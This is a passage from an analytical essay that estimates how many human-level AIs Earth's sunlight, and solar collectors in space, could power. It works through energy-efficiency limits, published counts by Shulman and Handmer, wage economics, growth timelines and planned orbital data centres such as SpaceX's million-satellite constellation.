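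Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, and agreed that he should have said so every time. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what engineers might one day build. Cannell thought reversible computing might never be practical, and described the field as one researcher, Michael Frank, and some students. Vaire's test chip has since recovered some energy, but far too little to show whether reversible computing can be practical.

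Estimates for chips support Cannell's number but not his appeal to thermodynamics. Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit for CMOS, which includes wires, works out to about 5,300 eV per 8-bit operation, close to his 6,000. But an 8-bit multiplier made of ordinary gates that switch reliably would need only about 25 to 250 eV, excluding wires. The larger figures therefore reflect the energy used by wires and by the devices engineers expect to be able to make, and a better device could use less.

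Cannell's estimate of the energy that wires use is also open to doubt. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, a reader pointed out that a standard network cable carries ten billion bits per second over 100 metres, using 2 to 5 watts at each end. That is less energy per bit per metre than even the lowest version of Cannell's formula gives. Cannell answered that his formula correctly predicts the capacitance of ordinary wires, which determines the energy loss in conventional chips.

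Other readers objected that a brain with efficient parts can still do unnecessary work. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, which is too slow for recognising an image by a method that needs thousands of steps in a row. A computer can use such a method, which might take fewer operations overall. Cannell doubted that these methods would save much energy on everything a brain does, but his calculation of the energy per operation doesn't rule them out.

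Cannell also considered memory, which estimates in FLOP/s leave out. A single 2021 AI chip could perform a brain's arithmetic but had less than a thousandth of its memory. He proposed spreading one brain-sized network over about 1,000 chips and running 1,000 copies of the same mind on them, which would take a megawatt, or 1 kW per copy. One reader replied that $2,000 a year for electricity is trivial beside a salary, which is true while power is plentiful. On a planet that already used all its sunlight, though, each extra kilowatt would have to be taken from another use.

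### What better software could save

Cutting the compute per mind tenfold would let the same electricity run ten times as many minds, as would covering ten times as much land with equally good panels. Some of this saving is available now. Yang and Armour found two models with nearly equal scores on the same hardware, one of which used 27 times as much energy as the other. Most of the models and settings they tested were less extreme, but among those that an alternative beat on both score and energy, the median energy use was still 2.6 to 4.8 times what was needed. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit weights saved about a quarter of the energy with almost no loss of accuracy.

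Forethought expects far more, estimating that software could raise "effective compute", the amount of computing older software would need for the same result, by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts with a human's lifetime of learning, which it puts at 10^24 FLOP, or about 30 years at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s. It assumes that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 FLOP to train, so matching the efficiency of human learning would save five orders of magnitude. Better teaching material and better algorithms than the brain's would save another 4 to 10, for a total of 9 to 15.

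This estimate is for training, and it can't apply in full to running a trained model. Dividing 10^15 FLOP/s by 10^12 leaves 1,000 operations per second, enough for a language model with 500 parameters to write one token a second. Nobody thinks a model that small could do a skilled person's job. Forethought gives no separate figure for the compute needed to run a model. If the true requirement were at the bottom of Carlsmith's main range, software would reduce his central estimate by a factor of 100. Current AI workers use about 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which is already a reduction by a factor of 20 on the tasks they can do.

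Prices are a loose guide to energy use, though they suggest faster progress. *Photons = Tokens* cites an estimate that the cost of running a language model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper chips and thinner profit margins, which don't reduce electricity use. Developers also spend much of the saving on more capable systems. In Yang and Armour's tests, letting a model reason before it answered multiplied its energy use by 3.7 on average and raised its score by a median of 4.5 points.

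## How many AIs could Earth's sunlight run?

We can estimate how many AIs could run by dividing the available computation by the amount one AI needs. *Counting AGIs*, a forum post about how many human-level AIs could run when the first ones appear, uses this method. We can also divide the available power in watts by the power one AI needs.

The table uses three figures for the power needed to run one AI. A present-day AI worker takes about 510 watts. A machine that performs 10^15 FLOP/s in FP16 would take 3.4 watts at Ho and colleagues' limit on CMOS energy efficiency, or 20 watts if it matched the brain's efficiency. The table assumes that all the electricity goes to computers.

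| Area under panels | Power for computers | Present AI worker (510 W) | 10^15 FLOP/s at the CMOS ceiling (3.4 W) | Brain's efficiency (20 W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land | 30 TW | 59 billion | 9 trillion | 1.5 trillion |
| 10% of land | 350 TW | 690 billion | 100 trillion | 18 trillion |
| All land | 3,500 TW | 7 trillion | 1,000 trillion | 180 trillion |
| Whole surface of Earth | 14,000 TW | 27 trillion | 4,100 trillion | 700 trillion |

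Even the smallest count is seven times the number of people alive, about 8.2 billion.

The CMOS column depends on two uncertain numbers. If a brain's work takes 10^17 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, every count in that column falls a hundredfold. If Frank and Edwards are right about the limits of chips' energy efficiency, 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 36 watts, and panels on 10% of land would power 10 trillion minds.

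Measurements of present systems leave almost as much uncertainty. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 400,000 to about 300 million for the number of digital workers OpenAI could run on about 480,000 H100-equivalents. At 700 watts per chip, plus overhead, a worker running around the clock would use between 6 and 4,300 watts. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* originally assumed 140 million tokens per workday at $5 per million. After a reader pointed to data from real jobs, its author cut the central values to 12 million tokens and $1.40. Because the post treats energy as proportional to spending, this lowered the energy per worker about fortyfold. With the original figures, solar panels on 10% of land would run only 3.4 billion workers.

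Replacing present human labour would need far less than any of these totals. On the post's revised figures, AI would use about 20 kilowatt-hours to do one human workday's work. If AI systems did half the work of the world's 3.6 billion workers, 250 days a year, they would draw about 1 TW on average, a thirtieth of the supply from 1% of land.

### The published counts

Shulman told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere, and that harvesting 5% or 10% of it would provide a million watts per living person. Assuming 20 watts for a brain and 100 for a body, he concluded that each person's share could sustain 50,000 brain-equivalents of AI and 10,000 human-sized robots, though either alone would use the whole million watts. For eight billion people, 50,000 each would total 4 × 10^14 brain-equivalents.

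His inputs allow slightly more than a million watts per person, since 5% of the sunlight he assumes is 1.25 million watts each. But a million watts for everyone alive is 8,200 TW, and after losses, supplying that would require the panels in the whole-surface case to cover three-fifths of the planet. Panels covering all land but no sea would provide about 430 kilowatts per person, enough for 21,000 brain-equivalents.

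In 2020 he had estimated that a planet covered in solar panels could support hundreds of trillions of human bodies living at subsistence level, or quadrillions of brains or equally efficient computers. He put the energy supply at a thousand times present use, which is 20,000 TW. That would sustain 200 trillion bodies, ignoring the energy lost in making food, or one quadrillion brains, so "quadrillions" is a little high.

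Handmer's 2024 post gives two estimates of how many human-equivalent AIs Earth's sunlight could run. The first, for H100s, is 150 billion, which is his planetary total of 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP/s divided by an assumed 10^17 FLOP/s per brain. The second, for computers as efficient as brains, is 5 quadrillion, but 173,000 TW divided by 20 watts is 8.65 quadrillion. The gap probably comes from rounding the number of H100s needed to match a brain. At his own 60 teraFLOP/s per chip, that would take 1,667 H100s, but he used 1,000. He had these drawing 700 kilowatts, or 35,000 times a brain's power, and 35,000 times 150 billion is 5.25 quadrillion.

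The last column of this table applies each price to the 14,000 TW of the whole-surface case.

| Estimate | Published count | Recomputed from its own inputs | With 14,000 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman 2024, 20 W | 4 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 to 10^15 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Shulman 2020, 20 W | quadrillions | 10^15 | 7 × 10^14 |
| Handmer, H100s at 10^17 FLOP/s per brain | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^10 |
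| Handmer, 20 W | 5 × 10^15 | 8.65 × 10^15 | 7 × 10^14 |

Shulman's and Handmer's figures for the available solar power differ by about a factor of ten. The power needed per AI matters much more, since Handmer's two counts differ 33,000-fold for the same sunlight. Part of that gap comes from his choice of 10^17 FLOP/s per brain, which is 100 times Carlsmith's central estimate, and part comes from his low figure for the speed of an H100. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain and the chip's full FP16 rating, H100s in the whole-surface case would run 20 trillion brain-equivalents, close to the 27 trillion present AI workers in the first table.

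### Speed, size and working hours

The counts assume that every AI works at about human speed, but an operator could run fewer copies faster. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very rapid progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human thinking speed. Simple multiplication makes this equivalent to 50 million copies at human speed. By the same arithmetic, panels on 10% of land could run 18 trillion brain-efficient minds at human speed or 350 billion at 50 times that speed.

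Running each AI faster reduces the number of copies sunlight can support more than proportionally, because fast answers take more energy per operation. Speed is still worthwhile when each step of a job depends on the one before, while extra copies help when the work divides into parts that can be done at the same time.

The number of AIs depends even more on their size. Shulman expects some tasks to need models with a thousandth of a brain's computation and others to need models much larger than a brain. If each small model used 0.02 watts, 1% of the power in the 10% case would run 175 trillion of them, ten times the number of brain-sized models that all of the power could run.

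Working hours add a smaller factor. A computer can work all 8,760 hours of a year and a full-time employee works about 2,000, so an AI that runs continuously and matches people hour for hour does the work of 4.4 of them. *Counting AGIs* compares total output instead, likening 100 million AGIs, each as productive as a typical American worker, to a doubling of the US workforce. The country had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, so the increase would be closer to three-quarters. If each of the 100 million AGIs matched an American worker's hourly output and ran continuously, together they would do the work of about 440 million people.

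Converting AI work into human hours is doubtful. Eight one-hour tasks aren't necessarily equivalent to one eight-hour task, as *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* points out. Studies that measure how long a task AI can complete often count a length as achievable if the system succeeds half the time. At that rate, an employer who needs a finished result would pay for two attempts on average, plus the cost of checking which one worked.

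### Robots, factories and people

Shulman's figure of 100 watts per robot is what a human body uses. Current humanoid robots draw several hundred watts, but the body is a small part of the total energy use either way. Humanity uses 20 TW, or 2.4 kilowatts per person, which is 24 times what human bodies use. Most of the rest goes to furnaces, vehicles, buildings and machines. If about half of the 20 TW goes to industry and freight, each of the world's workers has roughly 3 kilowatts of equipment running on their behalf.

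A robot that does similar work would need similar equipment. If its body used another 500 watts, each robot would need 3.5 kilowatts, and Shulman's million watts would run about 290 robots instead of 10,000.

Panels on 10% of land would deliver about 43 kilowatts per living person. One way to divide this is to give computers 30%, let each person use as much energy as an average American does now, and leave the rest for robots and their factories:

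| Use | Power per person | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 13 kW | 25 present AI workers, or 640 minds at 20 W |
| The person's own use | 10 kW | present American energy use |
| Robots and factories | 20 kW | about 6 robots |

The robots also need AI workers to control them, and these come out of the computing share. At present prices, this would take 6 of the 25 AI workers, leaving 19 for everything else.

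These shares are choices, and the 3.5 kilowatts for a robot and its equipment is a rough guess that better factories could lower. But as chips improved, physical work would take much more power relative to thought. Giving up one robot and its equipment would free enough power for seven of today's AI workers, or for 175 minds running on 20 watts each.

An average per person also doesn't measure how the power would be distributed. Shulman gave population densities of about 8,000 people per square kilometre for Singapore and two or three for Canada and Australia. A square kilometre covered in panels would deliver about 22 MW after losses. If countries kept what their own land produced, each Singaporean would have under 3 kW, enough to run five present AI workers. At three people per square kilometre, each Australian would have about 7 MW, enough to run 14,000.

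### Fifty billion dollars a year each

Shulman also estimated what the thinking would be worth. Millions of Americans earn over $100 an hour, and a brain-equivalent that worked every hour of the year at $100 an hour would earn $876,000. He called this close to a million dollars and told 80,000 Hours that 50,000 brain-equivalents per person would supply more than $50 billion of skilled labour a year. Without the rounding, the total is $43.8 billion per person, or $350 quintillion for eight billion people, which is about three million times the world's present output.

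Today's wages reflect how scarce skilled people are, and nobody would pay $100 an hour for a fifty-thousandth adviser. Some of these prices have already fallen. According to Epoch AI, a software engineer might charge $50 to $100 for an hour of debugging, and GPT-5 could do the same work for $1 to $10 when it can manage the task.

At $0.06 per kilowatt-hour, the same million-watt budget costs about $530,000 a year, roughly 83,000 times less than the labour at today's wages. This excludes the cost of the chips, and electricity would become more expensive if sunlight became the scarce input.

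Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where wages would settle. An economist at Yale who also advises Anthropic on economics, he assumes that computers can do every kind of work, each at some finite cost in compute. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which growth can do without. As compute expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work. If all work is of that kind, output becomes:

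> output = A × (Q + human compute)

Q is the compute available, human compute is the amount needed to reproduce everything that people do, and A is the output from one unit of compute. A worker earns A times the amount of compute needed to replace them. People in supplementary jobs that stay with humans earn less than their replacement would cost, since otherwise automating those jobs would save money.

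Restrepo's formula also puts an upper limit on labour's share of income. At 10^15 FLOP/s each, all living people together provide 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP/s. Solar panels on 10% of land could power H100s providing 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP/s in FP16, which would limit labour's share to 1.6%. With chips at the CMOS ceiling, the limit would be 0.008%.

The model supports one part of Shulman's reasoning, that once machines can do everything, doubling the compute doubles output. But it doesn't support the $100 wage. When a shortage of compute sets the pace of automation, the value of each unit of compute falls steadily until it settles at A, and Restrepo doesn't estimate A.

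### Scarce land and energy

Restrepo also assumes that compute grows without limit, which sunlight alone couldn't support. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds a case in which compute stops growing at a maximum. Some human jobs could then last because automating them would take a large but finite amount of compute.

A fixed supply of land and energy is a bigger problem for Restrepo's claim that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. He reasons that workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He concedes that this fails if output depends on other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them. On a planet short of sunlight, a square kilometre of farmland would compete with panels that could power 43,000 of today's AI workers. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply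 of land and energy, but that help ends once panels cover all the available ground. Even if total wages fell, he argues, wages and income from land together would still rise, but this helps only people who own land or receive a share of its income.

Shulman accepts that the price of thinking would collapse. He told 80,000 Hours that if energy grew a hundredfold or a thousandfold and cognitive labour grew millions of times, the price of a lawyer's time would have to fall by a factor of tens of thousands relative to that of a piece of toast. People would spend most of their money on whatever had grown least. Similarly, computers already do billions of times as much arithmetic as the clerks they replaced, but that arithmetic isn't worth billions of times the clerks' wages.

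Shulman estimated that each doubling of compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, a millionfold increase in compute would raise revenue only 16-fold. He attributes the low return to how few tasks computers could do, and expects revenue to at least double with each doubling of compute once AI can replace people across the economy. The value of a planet's worth of AI depends heavily on whether he is right.

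He replies that bottlenecks would limit growth only after the economy had already grown a great deal. If AI can't improve a sector that makes up 1% of the economy, everything else might have increased a thousandfold by the time that sector reaches 99% of spending, and he thinks people would then be at least a hundred times richer. Farming once dominated the economy too, and mechanising it didn't prevent later growth.

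This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI would barely raise output, but a hundredfold gain is far short of a three-millionfold one. Shulman's million watts per person is about 400 times present energy use. For each person's share to be worth $43.8 billion, every joule would have to produce nearly 8,000 times as much value as it does now. Software and medical advice might conceivably do that. Steel, food and houses could not come close, because each takes a certain amount of energy to make.

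If natural resources became the limit, much of the income would go to whoever owned them. Shulman suggests that governments could auction rights to the resources and share the proceeds, which would discourage production far less than taxing wages or investment does. He gives the example of someone who could earn $500,000 a year by working but would receive $100 million from a share of the resources. He expects voters in democracies to demand such payments, but warns that dictators who no longer needed their citizens as workers or soldiers might keep the money.

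## How soon could growth reach the bound, and could computing in space pass it?

Panels on 1% of land could supply more than 500 times the power that the world's data centres use now. That looks like plenty of room, but anything that grows by a steady percentage each year gets through such a gap in decades. The wait is:

> time to a limit = ln(limit ÷ present level) ÷ growth rate

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the formula treats growth as continuous. Data centres of every kind drew about 55 GW on average in 2025. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), a design study, gives a similar 52 GW. With growth of 15% a year and a limit of 10,000 TW, which lies between the all-land and whole-surface cases:

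> ln(10,000 TW ÷ 0.055 TW) ÷ 0.15 = 12.1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 81 years

That is 17.5 doublings of 4.6 years each. Adding the 15% once a year instead of continuously gives 87 years.

| Limit on power for computers | Doublings left | At 3% a year | At 15% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of land, 30 TW | 9.1 | 210 years | 42 years | 9 years |
| 10% of land, 350 TW | 12.6 | 292 years | 58 years | 13 years |
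| All land, 3,500 TW | 16.0 | 369 years | 74 years | 16 years |
| 10,000 TW | 17.5 | 404 years | 81 years | 17 years |
| Whole surface, 14,000 TW | 18.0 | 415 years | 83 years | 18 years |

The date when growth reaches the limit depends only weakly on the size of the limit and much more on the growth rate. At 15% annual growth, covering all land instead of 1% of it delays that date by 32 years. If the 55 GW figure is wrong by a factor of two, the date moves by less than five years. If people wanted 15% more computation each year, a tenfold gain in operations per joule would delay it by 15 years. Halving the growth rate would double the wait.

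### Nachtrieb and Smith's countdown

Nachtrieb and Smith use the same formula, written t = k/r, where r is the growth rate and k is the logarithm of the ratio between the limit and present demand. They take r from the growth of data-centre capacity, which was 12.7% a year from 2015 and 15% a year over the latest five years. World energy use grew only 2.1% a year between 1964 and 2024.

For the sunlight that Earth intercepts, k is 9.1, the natural logarithm of the ratio of 5.47 million to 633 exajoules a year. At 15% growth, the limit is 61 years away.

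This calculation applies data centres' growth rate of 15% a year to all 633 exajoules of energy humanity uses, although data centres account for about 0.3% of that. Nobody has seen energy use for heating, transport and steelmaking grow that fast. If only data centres' energy use grew at 15% a year, it would take 100 years to match the sunlight Earth intercepts. The paper's simulation avoids this problem by growing AI's demand at 15% a year and all other demand at 2%. In the simulation, panels cover the "terrestrial surface" around 2100, about 15 years after the simple formula would have used up the sunlight.

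The 15% may also be too low for AI alone. Epoch AI's figures for computing capacity and chip efficiency imply that the power drawn by AI chips roughly doubles every year. If it kept doubling from about 20 GW, it would reach 10,000 TW in 19 years.

Nachtrieb and Smith argue more convincingly that a larger stock of fuel doesn't help for long. Even for all the deuterium in the oceans, k is only 22, so a civilisation that burned nothing else would use it up in 147 years at 15% growth.

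### The boiling point

For their "Kelvin limit", the point at which new heat from fusion and other sources brings the surface to boiling (373 K), the formula is:

> k = ln[(absorbed sunlight ÷ present energy use) × ((373 ÷ T)^4 − 1)]

Earth absorbs about 6,050 times as much sunlight as the energy people use. Nachtrieb and Smith use a starting temperature, T, of 255 K, which gives a k of 10.0 and a wait of 67 years at 15% growth.

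But the formula starts from 255 K, which is Earth's radiating temperature, while the ground is already at 288 K. It therefore models heating a planet without a greenhouse effect to boiling. Starting from 288 K lowers k to 9.3 and the wait to 62 years. Even this estimate assumes a constant greenhouse effect, but the effect would strengthen as the planet warms.

The correction matters less than the choice of boiling as the limit. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that Earth would become too hot for people to live on long before its surface reached boiling point. On the central estimate of climate sensitivity, about 670 TW of new heat would warm the planet by 1 °C. If all energy use grew at 15% a year from 20 TW, it would reach 670 TW in 23 years.

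The post therefore calls 67 years an upper bound. It also assumes that the paper's starting demand covers only data centres, so it does not account for an error that makes the estimate too short. If data centres alone grew at 15%, the first degree of warming would take 63 years and boiling would take 101.

### Twenty years to pave the planet

Handmer estimated in 2024 that, at current rates of progress, solar panels would cover the whole world, including the oceans, in about 20 years. His earlier essay *Radical Energy Abundance* indicates the growth he had in mind, putting panel production at about 450 GW in 2023 and rising 40 to 50% a year.

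The world's solar panels delivered about 0.24 TW on average in 2024. Covering Earth's whole surface with panels would generate 28,000 TW before losses. If output grew 40 to 50% a year, it would take 29 to 35 years to reach that level. Reaching it in 20 years would require growth of 79% a year. At the recent rate of 30% a year, output would reach 46 TW in 20 years, which would require panels on a little under 1% of land.

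Handmer's essay also estimates that people might buy about 30 TW of solar power as electricity and 400 TW to make synthetic fuel. Together these are less than a sixtieth of what a planet fully covered in solar panels would generate. Demand for the rest would have to come from AI or another use that needs a similar amount of power.

### Machines that make machines

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, predicts much faster growth once robots can build robots. It first projects a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output as AI systems direct human workers. It then estimates in two ways how quickly a fully automated stock of robots and factories could double using today's physical technology.

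The first way compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half the value of their buildings and machines, so factories that made only more factories would take about two years to double. Forethought expects AI management to shorten this to a year or less. The second way starts from a humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and does work worth $240,000 a year, which would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories lengthens this to between one and two years, and removing the cost of human designers and managers shortens it to about one year. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

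Learning would then speed up growth. Judging by other industries, Forethought expects the number of robots to double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubles. It proposes days or weeks as the shortest possible doubling time for machines, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Like Shulman's cyanobacteria, these animals are weak evidence about industry, in their case because they eat food that other organisms have made.

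The economy might reach the limit of available sunlight before growth became that fast. It has only about 9.5 doublings left between today's 20 TW and the 14,000 TW of the whole-surface case. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the pace Forethought gives for the aggregate economy, the doubling time would be about six weeks when the economy reached the ceiling. With faster learning, it could still fall to days. Robots have more doublings left because they start from a much smaller number, which is partly why Forethought expects them to reach doubling times of less than a day before the planet is full.

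Binder's series on the same subject works from energy payback times, which limit how fast an economy can grow:

> maximum growth rate = 1 ÷ energy payback time

In Binder's tables for an economy that runs on today's solar farms, electricity has a payback time of 1.57 years, the longest of any sector. This alone would cap growth at 64% a year. Including the other sectors lowers the cap to 48%, a doubling every 17 months. With fossil fuels, the economy could double in about seven months, but Binder rejects this option because of the carbon dioxide.

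Delays also slow growth, since a half-built factory produces nothing. *The AI industrial explosion, part 3* includes a separate delay for each sector and finds growth of about 68% a year, or a doubling every 12 months, for an economy that keeps today's energy mix.

Such an economy would also have to start from almost nothing. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* imagines investors putting a fixed share of ordinary output into an automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. If they invest an amount I each year and the sector grows at rate g, its capital after t years is:

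> K = (I ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Doubling the investment brings every later milestone forward by only one doubling time, about a year. Binder expects the changeover to take several years.

He also asks how fast a solar power system could copy itself if engineers designed it only for that. Most of the weight of today's panels is there to make them last decades outdoors. His version is a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre and lasts one year. With iron-air batteries and 1,000 km of power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. With factories and delays included, it could double every 16 days. Starting from the 0.4 TW that panels deliver now, it would cover all land in under eight months.

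This is the weakest of Binder's estimates, because it is based on a design that exists only on paper rather than on what industries have done. The film needs perovskite tandem cells that nobody makes at scale, and the batteries need a catalyst that lasts a year but has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Binder also relied on an AI model to size many of the factories. Still, the estimate shows that the energy needed to build panels is unlikely to be what limits growth to one doubling a year.

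### What could stop growth sooner

Money may limit growth first. At $30,000 for each H100, chips cost about $43 per watt. If AI's power use doubled every year from 20 GW, the chips for the eighth doubling would cost about $110 trillion, close to the world's yearly output. AI would then use about 5 TW, a sixth of what panels on 1% of land could supply. Much further growth would require far cheaper chips or a far larger economy. Both would follow if the argument about machines making machines is right.

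Nachtrieb and Smith list other factors that could slow growth. Electricity shortages could raise power prices and make AI less profitable, and hardware could become more efficient. Developers may also use up the stock of high-quality human text by 2032. Running out of text would mainly limit training, but most of the computation on a planet full of AI workers would go to running them.

Local opposition is already slowing construction. In the 2026 midterm elections, American voters approved dozens of proposals to restrict data centres, according to CBS News' *SpaceX gets FCC approval for 1 million satellites to build data centers*. Companies can often build elsewhere, but that is harder for a solar farm the size of Mongolia.

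Materials are a problem mainly in the larger cases. Binder's thin-film system would exceed the world's present reserves of iodine and caesium at around 100 TW, although seawater contains plenty of iodine and other cell designs could do without caesium. The system also needs about 0.9 million tonnes of copper per terawatt. Binder expects copper to run short only after panels cover most of the land, but the 1,500 million tonnes of known resources he lists would be enough for about 1,700 TW, and his all-land case is 6,000 TW. To reach that, builders would have to use aluminium for much of the wiring or mine poorer rock.

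Specialists disagree about whether chip supply would limit growth. In the comments on *The AI industrial explosion, part 1*, one reader expected the most advanced chip factories to be the main bottleneck because they are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips make up a small part of the physical capital, so an economy could build extra factories early to offset the delay. The reader answered that nobody knows whether money can speed up such a large expansion, and that the bottleneck might appear only after the fourth doubling. Binder's tables can't settle this because, as he acknowledged, they may obscure the most advanced factories within a broader sector. Reaching even the 10% case with H100s would take about 14 doublings of the present stock.

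Another reader asked who would buy everything, arguing that if people stay in control, the economy should grow only as fast as they want more things. Others answered that states might use the output for an arms race, which has no natural end. The person who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), said that Binder's work shows that such an explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

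### Sunlight that misses Earth

Collectors in space can use sunlight that would miss Earth. The Sun emits 3.86 × 10^26 watts, about 2.2 billion times what Earth intercepts, but growth would cover that ratio in only 31 doublings. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, going from using all of Earth's sunlight to using all of the Sun's output would take 143 years at 15% growth.

Growth would then need energy from other stars. A civilisation that fills a sphere of radius X must push its border outwards at a speed of rX/3 to keep its energy supply growing at a rate r. At 15% a year, the border reaches the speed of light when the radius is 20 light-years, so growth cannot continue at that rate beyond that size.

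Collectors orbiting close to Earth could capture much less than the Sun's total output. A complete shell of them 1,000 km up would catch only a third more sunlight than Earth does, and most of the light it caught would otherwise have reached Earth. Going far beyond Earth's bound would require collectors in orbit around the Sun.

In some near orbits the Sun almost never sets, which gives solar panels a clear advantage over those on the ground. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025) describes Project Suncatcher, Google's plan to put satellites carrying its AI chips in these orbits, which follow the line between day and night. A panel there collects up to eight times as much energy in a year as one at middle latitudes on the ground. The researchers think this band of orbits has room for terawatts of computing,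 which is less than panels on 1% of land could support.

The satellites would compute in orbit and send down only data, so they would not heat Earth the way beamed power does.

### Getting rid of the heat

A vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the area it needs. A flat radiator loses heat from both faces, and a good surface emits about 90% of the theoretical maximum:

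> heat per square metre of radiator = 2 × 0.9 × σT^4

| Radiator temperature | Heat lost per square metre | Area needed for 250 kW |
|---|---|---|
| 27 °C | 830 W | 302 m² |
| 57 °C | 1,210 W | 207 m² |
| 87 °C | 1,710 W | 146 m² |
| 113 °C | 2,270 W | 110 m² |

A radiator at 57 °C would need an area of about 0.6 square metres to cool an H100. Solar panels that convert 30% of the light produce about 410 watts per square metre in space, so the radiator would be about a third the size of the panels that power the chip. Cooling adds weight, but it is no barrier in principle.

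The last row matches a real proposal. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* describes the planned satellites as having 110 square metres of double-sided radiator and up to 250 kW of peak electrical power. To shed 250 kW continuously, the radiators would have to run at about 113 °C, hotter than most current chips tolerate. At 60 °C they could shed about 140 kW, or somewhat less after absorbing some of Earth's infrared. The satellites may run hotter than computers on the ground, or their chips may draw much less than the panels' peak.

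### A million satellites

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the US communications regulator to launch up to a million of these satellites. It called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that uses the full output of its star (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). At 250 kW each, a million satellites would supply 250 GW, which is four and a half times what data centres use now but less than 1% of the smallest capture case. That power would still have to double 50 times to match the Sun's output.

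The constellation would also spend more time in the dark than SpaceX's talk of near-constant sunlight suggests. A table of representative orbits in SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) puts half of the satellites in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator. At the altitudes listed, these satellites would spend roughly a fifth to a third of each orbit in Earth's shadow.

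The regulator approved the plan on 25 November 2026, over objections from Amazon, Viasat and the American Astronomical Society about collisions and debris. Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) quotes Amazon calling the effort a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan". The approval is limited. According to TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation*, it covers certain backup radio links, and SpaceX must submit more documents before it deploys satellites outside the debris conditions that the regulator has already accepted. SpaceX had asked to be excused from deployment deadlines, but the licence requires one working satellite by November 2033, half the constellation by 2038 and all of it by November 2040. About 17,000 satellites in total are in orbit now.

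Other companies have smaller plans. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) lists applications for 88,000 satellites from the start-up Starcloud and 51,600 from Smith's employer, Blue Origin. Google proposes its first launches as early as 2027. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Receives Government Approval to Launch Space Data Centers* (2026) calls SpaceX's plan "unproven". *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes an immediate jump to data centres in orbit as impractical and proposes three stages, beginning with AI that runs on single satellites for their own missions.

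Radiation looks manageable, at least for running models. When Google's researchers put one of their chips in a proton beam, the chip's memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the dose they expect over a five-year mission. They estimate that radiation would corrupt about one answer in three million, but they don't yet know how such errors would affect training.

### Cost and weight

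Handmer doubted in 2024 that computing in space could ever compete with computing on spare land. He guessed that computing satellites would cost about $10 per watt to build and $30 per watt to launch, while panels and batteries on the ground would supply power around the clock for less than $4 per watt.

Launch could become much cheaper, according to Google's figures. SpaceX's price per kilogram has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total mass it has launched. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues expect the price to fall below $200 per kilogram by about 2035 if that trend continues, which would require around 180 launches a year of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Launching satellites similar to SpaceX's current ones would then cost about $810 a year per kilowatt, compared with the $570 to $3,000 a year per kilowatt that American data centres now spend on electricity.

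Over a five-year life, $810 per kilowatt a year comes to about $4 per watt, the same as Handmer's price for solar power and batteries on the ground. The comparison leaves out the satellite itself, which he prices at $10 per watt. Including it makes orbit more expensive, but not prohibitively so, because he puts a complete data centre at around $50 per watt, mostly for computers. The comparison also leaves out repairs, which a technician on the ground can make in minutes. Handmer's doubt therefore still holds at today's launch prices, but it would be much weaker if Google's forecast came true.

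Weight is a harder limit than price. Google's numbers imply about 20 kilograms of satellite per kilowatt. SpaceX says its rockets could eventually lift millions of tonnes a year. If they lifted five million tonnes a year and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 25 million tonnes and 1.25 TW, because later launches would only replace worn-out satellites. Matching panels on 1% of land would take 24 times that power, or about 120 million satellites of SpaceX's design. Computing in space could pass the bound on the ground only with much lighter or longer-lasting satellites, or with factories that build them from material already in space.

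Even on SpaceX's schedule, computing in orbit would start well behind computing on the ground. If a million satellites supplied 250 GW in 2040 and their power then grew by 15% a year, they would pass 14,000 TW in about 2113. Data centres on the ground, growing at the same rate from 55 GW in 2025, would reach that level in 2108.
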